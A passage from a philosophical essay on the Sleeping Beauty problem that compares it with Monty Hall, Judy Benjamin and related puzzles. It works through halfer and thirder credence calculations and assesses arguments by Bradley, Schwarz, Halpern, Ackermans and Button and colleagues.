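A host who chooses at random has q = 1/2, so the contestant's credence in X remains 1/3 and she should switch. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) also works through the extreme values. When q = 0, the host avoids Y whenever he can, so if he opens it, the car must be behind Z. When q = 1, he opens Y whenever he can, so the contestant learns only that there is a goat behind it, and her credence in X rises to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis call this host Lazy Monty and imagine that door Z has a stiff latch.

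The contestant's credence in X also rises to 1/2 if the host opens Y or Z at random, without regard to where the car is, and happens to reveal a goat. The chance that he opens Y and reveals a goat is 1/2 if the car is behind X and 1/2 if it is behind Z. She sees the same door and the same goat as before, but switching no longer helps. A popular argument for switching holds that the contestant learns nothing about X because the host was not allowed to open it. Fallis and Lewis object that the random host is not allowed to open X either, yet her credence in X changes.

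Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain when a person can ignore the protocol. They distinguish a "naive" space, which lists only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated" one, which also includes what the person might observe in each state. Conditionalizing in the naive space gives the right answer only when the observation was equally likely in every state it leaves open. In Monty Hall, the naive space contains the three positions of the car, and this condition holds when the host opens door Y only if q = 1. No value of q makes the naive answer right for both doors, because a host with q = 1 opens Z only when the car is behind Y, and the naive answer is badly wrong whenever he does.

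The contestant's q/(1 + q) has the same form as m/(1 + m), Beauty's credence in heads if her prior for Monday is m. Karlander and Spectre do not make this comparison. The formulas match because in each problem the evidence leaves two hypotheses that started out equally likely, one of which guaranteed the evidence. A car behind Z guarantees that the host opens Y, and tails guarantees that "this day" is a waking-day. The evidence has a probability of only q if the car is behind X, and only m if the coin landed heads. Both formulas give 1/3 when the unknown is 1/2. The halfer's m = 1 corresponds to q = 1, which is the contestant's situation when facing Lazy Monty.

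The analogy is limited because q describes a host's habits, which a viewer could estimate by watching enough shows, whereas m is a credence about the date, which no random process selects.

There is also a difference in what the two people can expect. Before the host opens a door, the contestant can work out that her credence in X will be q/(1 + q) if he opens Y and (1 − q)/(2 − q) if he opens Z. The probabilities of these events are (1 + q)/3 and (2 − q)/3, so the average is

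q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = 1/3,

which is the credence she already has. If one door would lower it, the other would raise it. Beauty has no such balance. On the thirder's view every waking takes her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and nothing she can observe on an unremarkable day of the experiment takes it the other way. An outsider does have the balance. If Walleghem's prince finds Beauty asleep, his credence in heads should rise slightly, to 47/93 if each waking lasts an hour in a 48-hour experiment. Walleghem argues that Beauty should have the same credence if she knew that she was dreaming.

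### Judy Benjamin, soundproof booths and a die

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares the problem to van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin puzzle. Judy is lost in either Red or Blue territory, each of which is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she is equally likely to be in any of the four quadrants. In the version Bovens uses, a fully reliable source tells her that if she is in Red, she is in the Headquarters area. This rules out one of the four quadrants, much as waking rules out heads-and-Tuesday. Bovens argues that because of this likeness, the two problems should have the same solution, a credence of 1/3 in Red and 1/3 in heads.

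Later that year, Bovens and Ferreira replied to Bovens's own paper, objecting that its argument rests on the updating error Shafer had described. They argue that Judy should update on having received this message out of the many she might have received, rather than on the message alone. They illustrate the point with Monty Hall, which, according to their title, "drives a wedge" between Judy's problem and Beauty's.

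A small calculation shows how much the other possible messages matter to Judy. Suppose the source's rule is always to tell her which part of Red she is in if she is in Red, choosing a part at random when she is really in Blue. The message she received was then certain in the Red Headquarters quadrant and had a 1/2 chance in each Blue quadrant. Her credence in Red should be

(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 1/2.

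If instead the source rules out a quadrant at random from the three she is not in, her credence should be 1/3.

This kind of doubt applies less to Beauty's evidence, because for each combination of coin and day she is either awake or asleep, and nobody chooses what to tell her. Grünwald and Halpern prove that naive conditionalization always works when the possible observations do not overlap, as "awake" and "asleep" do not. So if Beauty may start from four equally likely combinations of coin and day, 1/3 follows without further assumptions about messages. A halfer has to object to that starting point, by denying that Beauty can pick out a day to reason about independently of being awake on it. The theorem does not help with that question, because Grünwald and Halpern assume that people remember everything they observe and that the world does not change, and neither assumption holds for Beauty.

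Janssen and Pernice (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty on Monty Hall*, replace Beauty's wakings with contestants on a game show. Three candidates wait in soundproof booths. The host has secretly assigned one of them to heads and two to tails. He tosses a coin and calls up everyone in the matching group. A candidate's chance of being called is 1/3 after heads and 2/3 after tails, so if she is called, her credence in heads should be 1/3. Janssen and Pernice suggest that halfers are answering a different question, about an arbitrary run of the experiment rather than an arbitrary waking. They also combine Sleeping Beauty with the Monty Hall problem. If Beauty wakes twice when her first choice of door was right and once when it was wrong, the extra waking cancels the advantage of switching, and she should be indifferent between switching and staying.

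The booth example makes the arithmetic easy to accept. But a candidate can notice that her buzzer has stayed silent, so a halfer can reply as Burock does to BELL.

In *Let's Make a Deal*, Woodcock (2025) goes further and argues that the Monty Hall and Sleeping Beauty problems are entirely equivalent. A die roll determines how a car labelled Sunday and two goats labelled Monday and Tuesday are arranged behind doors A, B and C. The contestant cannot see the labels. If she has chosen the car, the host reveals the Monday goat. Suppose she chooses A and he opens B. Three rolls are still possible, only one of them even, so her credence in an even number falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as Beauty's credence in heads does.

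But if the host opens C, the other three results remain, and two of them are even, so her credence in an even number *rises* to 2/3. Woodcock gets 1/3 every time because the host switches to asking about odd numbers when he opens C. The researchers always ask Beauty about heads, so the equivalence fails where Monty Hall differs from her problem.

### One memory on Wednesday

The rules for waking Beauty are clear, and Woodcock also thinks that this frees her problem of the ambiguity in the puzzle about two boys. But the rules do not settle how a particular day is picked out as "this day". Karlander and Spectre show in a footnote how much can depend on this.

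Karlander and Spectre imagine Beauty on Wednesday, after the experiment. The researchers have promised that she will remember only one waking, without knowing which. If she remembers the last waking, Karlander and Spectre say her credence in heads should be 1/2, for the same reason as with l. If the remembered waking is chosen at random, they say her position is like the one she was in during the experiment, so she can repeat the original calculation and reach 1/3.

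They do not say how the researchers choose the random memory, and there are two obvious ways to do it. The researchers could draw a *day*, Monday or Tuesday, and let Beauty remember it only if she woke on it. She is then certain to have a memory after tails but has only a 1/2 chance of one after heads. If she finds that she has one,

Pr(Heads | memory) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

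They could instead draw one of the *wakings* that took place. After heads there is only one, so she is certain to have a memory however the coin landed, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

The footnote's wording fits better if the researchers draw a waking rather than a day, since they could not keep a promise of one memory if they drew a Tuesday that Beauty had slept through. On that reading, Karlander and Spectre's answer of 1/3 is wrong, because it requires the researchers to draw a day.

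The methods also differ in what Beauty should think if somebody then tells her that the waking she remembers was on Monday.

| What Beauty remembers | Heads | Heads, after learning it was Monday |
|---|---|---|
| A day drawn at random, if she woke on it | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A waking drawn from those that took place | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The last waking | 1/2 | 1 |
| The first waking | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a day is drawn, Beauty should have the thirder's credences. If a waking is drawn, she should have exactly a Lewisian halfer's credences, including the rise to 2/3, which is unobjectionable here. If she remembers the first waking, she should have Hawley's credences, since she is certain from the start that it was a Monday. Each position is therefore the right response to some way of picking out a day, and the dispute is partly about which of these ways "this day" resembles.

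It does not match any of them exactly. Nobody draws lots during the experiment, and after tails Beauty has the thought "this day" on both days, whereas on Wednesday she has one memory at most. Still, drawing a day seems closer than drawing a waking. The researchers can toss the coin on Monday evening, after Beauty has woken and referred to Monday. That morning they could have drawn a day but not a waking, because the coin had yet to determine which wakings there would be. This would also explain why 2/3 is sensible on Wednesday but looks so odd on Monday. On Wednesday, learning that she remembers Monday gives her evidence about a draw that depended on the coin, and on Monday no such draw has taken place.

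Drawing a day also treats all wakings alike, since each has a 1/2 chance of being the one she remembers. Drawing a waking guarantees that she remembers her only waking if the coin lands heads, but gives each waking only a 1/2 chance if it lands tails. A halfer who counts tosses rather than wakings will not be persuaded by this, and may prefer, like White, to describe Beauty's evidence as the fact that she wakes at least once. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) objects, much as Horgan did, that waking at least once is different from Beauty's noticing that she is awake now.

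When a day is drawn, Beauty would find on about a quarter of Wednesdays that she remembered nothing from that day, and could conclude that the coin had landed heads. During the experiment, by contrast, she can never notice that today is not a waking-day.

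## Whether waking is evidence when its absence could not be observed

Burock objected to BELL that Beauty could notice a silent bell but never a day she slept through. Seven years before Karlander and Spectre's paper appeared, the philosopher Darren Bradley had made much the same point against a similar argument for 1/3 by Cian Dorr.

In Dorr's 2002 variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. The coin affects only which drug they give her on Monday night, the ordinary one after tails or a weaker one after heads. The weaker drug delays her memories of Monday until she has been awake for a minute on Tuesday. During the first minute of any waking, she cannot tell the four combinations of coin and day apart, so she gives each a credence of 1/4. If the minute passes and no memories return, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Dorr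 argues that the original problem does not differ from this one in any way that matters.

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty: a note on Dorr's argument for 1/3*, accepts everything except that last step. A flood of memories would have made Beauty certain of heads, so its absence must make heads less likely. In the original experiment she can never wake to discover that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, so not discovering this gives her nothing to update on.

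Bradley is clearly right that if an observation would have raised a credence, its absence should lower it. But his objection depends on a stronger claim, that a fact can't be evidence for someone who could not have observed its absence. The stronger claim doesn't follow from the first, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

Karlander and Spectre do not cite Bradley or Dorr. Their reply that the tie between waking and reasoning is a superficial feature of the case concerns when Beauty could hold her prior. It does not adequately answer Bradley, because a Beauty who could reason throughout Tuesday could notice that nobody had woken her, and so would be another subject able to observe the absence of waking.

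### A dream that ends too early

Ackermans gives Beauty lucid dreams, in which she knows she is dreaming. These avoid this problem because they end early each morning, before the researchers would wake her. If the coin lands heads, she has no more thoughts on Tuesday after her dream ends, so she never learns that the researchers have let her sleep. As in the original case, she could not have observed the absence of a waking, but she now has an earlier credence that the waking can change. BELL and Dorr's variant gave her both an earlier credence and the chance to observe the alternative, so they could not show which of the two mattered.

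The argument has a weak form that uses only premises Lewis accepted. The dream tells Beauty nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. She doesn't know what day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to heads-and-Tuesday. If x is her credence in heads-and-Monday, x is therefore less than 1/2. Being woken rules out heads-and-Tuesday, which gives

Pr(Heads | woken today) = x / (x + 1/2).

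This is below 1/2 whenever x is below 1/2. If she also treats the two days as equally likely and independent of the coin, then during the dream she assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin result and day. So x is 1/4, and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

A halfer who still sides with Bradley can say that conditionalization works only when the possible pieces of evidence cover every case. Beauty can learn that the researchers have woken her today, but not that they haven't. Ackermans answers with an example in which someone knows that it is June but has no idea of the date. A fair coin is tossed out of their sight, and if it lands heads and today is not 1 June, they will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass, and they are still alive.

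They could never have observed their own death, yet their survival looks like excellent evidence for tails. The coin landing heads and the date being 1 June had a joint prior probability of 1/60, and tails had 1/2, so conditionalizing on survival gives heads a probability of (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31. To keep heads at 1/2, they would have to become 50 per cent confident both that the coin had landed heads and that it was 1 June. That seems absurd, and I think it refutes the general claim that an observation is not evidence if its absence could not have been observed.

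The example does not show that the original Beauty can update in the same way. The person in June had a credence for five seconds before the danger passed, and the dreaming Beauty has one before she wakes, but a Beauty who sleeps without dreaming does not. This is Pust's objection, not Bradley's. Ackermans replies that neither Elga nor Lewis says she doesn't dream. More importantly, a dream of this kind carries no information about the coin. If credences should depend only on evidence, a Beauty who has dreamt and one who has not should have the same credences once they are awake.

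Two kinds of halfer can avoid the dream argument's conclusion. Hawley's Beauty would be certain that it was Monday even while dreaming, so her x would be 1/2 and waking would change nothing. Double halfers can refuse to conditionalize on news about what happens "today". Ackermans used the dream argument against every kind of halfer in an earlier paper, *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder* (2024), but says in the 2026 version that the argument does not refute double halfing.

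### Schwarz: evidence for 1/3, credence of 1/2

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. He still thinks her credence should be 1/2, because he denies that people should always match their credences to their present evidence. On his view, earlier beliefs and the threat of losing information also matter.

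His question is which policy Beauty should adopt on Sunday if she wants her later beliefs to be as accurate as possible. Whatever credence x in heads the policy produces, she will hold it once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Take squared error as a simple measure of inaccuracy. The error is (1 − x)² after heads and x² at each waking after tails. If she averages the two tails errors, her expected error is

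1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²,

which is lowest when x = 1/2. If she adds them, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²,

which is lowest when x = 1/3.

Schwarz defends averaging with a story about teleportation. Tonight a machine will destroy Fred's body and rebuild it on one moon if a fair coin lands heads, or on two if it lands tails. Adding the errors instead would lead Fred to wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. It would also make people steadily more confident, without relevant evidence, in any theory on which they often split into copies. Bradley similarly objects in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* that thirders cannot avoid confirming the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics too easily.

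On this account, Dorr's variant differs from the original because Beauty wakes twice however the coin lands. Averaging therefore favours neither result, and she should move to 1/3 when her memories fail to return. This difference does not depend on what she could observe. Schwarz even says his argument for 1/2 would still hold if Beauty were awake on Tuesday after heads, as long as nobody had reset her memory.

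That last condition causes trouble because, as Ackermans points out, writers on the problem describe the memory loss differently, and averaging gives a different answer for each description.

| Version | When Beauty loses her memory | Credence in heads by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only after tails | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, however the coin lands | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 3/7 |

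In Lewis's version, Beauty wakes on Wednesday after heads with no memory of Monday, so her Wednesday beliefs also come directly from her Sunday policy. Heads then includes two occasions to average over, and Monday gets only half the weight. In Elga's version, tails also includes a Wednesday waking. But what Beauty will remember on Wednesday should not affect her beliefs on Monday, when she knows it isn't Wednesday.

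Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions. With the dreams added, however, the repaired rule gives 1/4 to each combination during the dream and so 1/3 on waking. (The paper prints 1/2 here, which looks like a slip, since according to its next sentence the dreams change the answer.) A halfer can therefore consistently treat the dreaming case as different, but must then accept that an uninformative dream changes what Beauty should believe about a coin. Beauty could also work out, without dreaming, what she would have believed if she had dreamt, and it is hard to see why she should ignore the result.

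Ackermans further objects that the best credence falls to about 0.42 if the Sunday policy also counts the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs after she learns that it is Monday. This objection is less damaging because it gives those later beliefs equal weight, which Schwarz's argument doesn't require.

### Halpern's two rules

The choice between averaging and adding has an older counterpart in Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004), which models the experiment as two complete courses of events, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. Beauty wakes once in the heads course and twice in the tails course. The model fully specifies when the researchers wake her, but she still needs a way to turn probabilities for whole courses into probabilities for the moment she is in.

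One rule divides the probability of each course among its wakings, so the heads waking gets 1/2 and the two tails wakings share the other 1/2. The other rule gives every waking the full probability of its course and then scales the three numbers down to sum to 1, so each gets 1/3. If the coin has probability β of landing heads, the probability of heads on waking is β under the first rule and β/(2 − β) under the second.

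The rules agree whenever every course contains the same number of moments that the person cannot tell apart. This is true of nearly all ordinary problems, so ordinary practice offers little guidance on which rule to use. They can also give very different answers. Suppose the coin has a 0.99 chance of heads, and the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. Dividing leaves her 99 per cent confident of heads, while scaling makes her 99 per cent confident of tails.

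Halpern says one reason to divide is that it preserves a form of conditionalization and of van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. He attributes the difficulty to Beauty not knowing what time it is, rather than to her forgetting. The same model would fit someone who forgets nothing but cannot feel time passing.

Dividing is also the double halfer's usual rule. In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) call it Compartmentalized Conditioning and trace it to a 1993 paper by Halpern and Mark Tuttle. Beauty first updates her credences about the world using only what she has learned about the world, then divides her credence in each possible world among the places she might occupy in it. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither heads nor tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

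This rule fits badly with Bradley's objection. In BELL, the bell rings at least once however the coin lands, so when Beauty hears it, she can rule out neither result, and the rule leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Silence would still make her certain of heads. At noon she would therefore know that her credence in heads could rise at six o'clock but could not fall. That is inconsistent with Bradley's own reasoning about the missing memories. A halfer who accepts 1/3 in BELL and 1/2 in the original problem needs a different rule.

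Ackermans (*A double-halfer embarrassment*, 2025) discusses another problem for double halfers, which Michael Titelbaum raised in 2012. Suppose the researchers toss a second fair coin on Tuesday, and the result affects nothing. A double halfer gives 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each tails day, so her credence that *today's* coin lands heads is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8. A thirder's is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Pust replied that this result is no special embarrassment for halfers. Ackermans argues that it is for double halfers, who have to let Beauty match her credence to the known chance for Monday's toss but not for today's.

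### Asleep, or awake and informed

Button and colleagues, including Spectre, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, use the two-coin case differently. In their version, the first coin determines whether the researchers wake Beauty once or twice, and the second determines the day if they wake her only once. The question is what her credence should be that the first coin landed heads.

Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. She can rule out heads followed by tails, which would have left her asleep that day. The remaining possibilities are two heads, which had a probability of 1/4 on Sunday, and tails on the first toss, which had a probability of 1/2. Her credence that the first toss landed heads becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. If she learns instead that it is Tuesday, the same reasoning gives 1/3. Button and colleagues then apply the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, as they call it. Under this principle,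 someone who would have the same credence whichever way a question turned out should have that credence already. Beauty should therefore have a credence of 1/3 before she learns the day.

They argue that halfers have to say 1/2, because the second coin only determines whether Beauty undergoes the original experiment or a copy with the days reversed. The argument needs no prior for "today" and doesn't require Beauty to set aside the fact that she is awake, so it avoids Pust's objection to the 2010 calculation.

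A double halfer can accept that her credence in heads should be 1/3 whichever day she learns it is, and reject the principle. A Lewisian halfer can instead satisfy the principle by giving credence 1/4 to each of the four possible wakings, so Button and colleagues are wrong to say that every halfer must violate it. Learning the day leaves her with one heads waking and one tails waking, equally likely, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. But she has to deny that it should be 1/3 once she knows the day. That is hard to defend, because on Sunday her credence in heads, given that the researchers would wake her on Monday, was 1/3.

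Halfers can reply with Halpern's observation that thirders also break a sure-thing principle, one applied over time, since a thirder's credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking whatever happens. Button and colleagues restrict their principle to what a person should believe at a single time. This restriction seems fair, because Beauty loses track of the date between Sunday and Monday, which is not the case when she wonders what day it is and then finds out.

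Their second argument bears on Bradley's objection. The researchers now wake Beauty on any day she would have slept through and immediately tell her that the first coin landed heads. On any other day they tell her nothing. Because she would now observe being told, their silence looks like evidence in a way that waking did not.

Button and colleagues claim that the difference is only one of framing. If Beauty knows the result on Sunday, forgets it overnight, and learns it again on Wednesday, none of this should affect her reasoning in between. If both coins land heads, telling her the result on Tuesday amounts to ending the experiment a day early. If they land heads and then tails, telling her on Monday amounts to starting it a day late. On this description, the researchers tell her nothing at any waking *during the experiment*, just as in the two-coin case.

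Karlander and Spectre are right that nothing should depend on which days count as part of the experiment. Even in Lewis's version of the original problem, Beauty can work out on Wednesday that she slept through Tuesday, because she remembers neither day. But a halfer can say that a day spent awake and informed differs from a day spent unconscious, whether or not it counts as part of the experiment. Schwarz argues this way, and notes that his rule does not support 1/2 when the researchers inform her. But the rule also counts Wednesdays, which brings back the problem of deciding which days to include.

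### Forty thousand coins

Button and colleagues next extend the informed version to 40,000 numbered coins, each of which the experimenters have tossed twice. Beauty wakes on both days, with no memory of the day before, and looks at a screen. If a coin's first toss landed heads, its number appears on the screen on one of the two days, and the second toss decides which. If the first toss landed tails, its number never appears.

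On either day the screen should show about 10,000 numbers. Of the roughly 30,000 missing coins, about 10,000 landed heads on the first toss and appear on the other day. The researchers picked one coin at random on Sunday, and Beauty does not see its number on the screen, so her credence that its first toss landed heads should be about 1/3. The usual objection to counting wakings, that it merely counts tails twice, does not apply here, because the argument counts only the coins missing from one screen at one time.

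The other 39,999 coins are independent of the chosen one. If they are irrelevant to it, Beauty should give the same answer when there is only one coin. A double halfer has to say the other coins are relevant, and her rule then gives a strange result even with two coins.

Suppose Beauty is asked whether coin 1 landed heads, and she sees neither number. She has learned only one thing about the world, that at least one day has a blank screen. This rules out only the cases where both coins landed heads but appear on different days, which have a total probability of 1/8. The remaining cases have a total probability of 7/8, and those where coin 1 landed heads have a probability of 3/8, so her credence in heads is (3/8) / (7/8) = 3/7. If she sees only the number 2, the same rule gives 1/3. Seeing a blank screen and seeing only the number 2 both lower her credence from 1/2, by different amounts,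 although coin 2 has no connection with coin 1.

In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr (2005) had made a similar point about the weather. If any view from the window would bring Beauty's credence close to 1/3, it seems irrational for her to keep it at 1/2 until she opens her eyes. A double halfer can accept this as a surprising discovery about irrelevant information. But real wakings are full of such details, so her credence would stay at 1/2 only in a laboratory with unusually little to observe.

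### How the 2010 paper figures in this debate

Little of this work discusses Karlander and Spectre's paper. Burock's rejection of BELL is the most direct response to one of its cases, while Hawley only lists the paper. Button and colleagues cite it once, in a footnote, as an earlier example of keeping Beauty awake on both days, but Spectre co-wrote both papers, so the citation is not independent. Ackermans's 2026 paper does not cite Karlander and Spectre.

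The other arguments bear only on the paper's premises. Bradley and Halpern wrote before it appeared, and their arguments, like those of Schwarz and Ackermans, concern whether Beauty can update on being awake and how she should spread her credence over the days. None of them examines the idea of a reference protocol. Halpern comes closest. He grants in a footnote that how a person learns something can matter, as in the Monty Hall problem, but sets the point aside as separate from the Sleeping Beauty problem, whereas Karlander and Spectre make it central to their solution.
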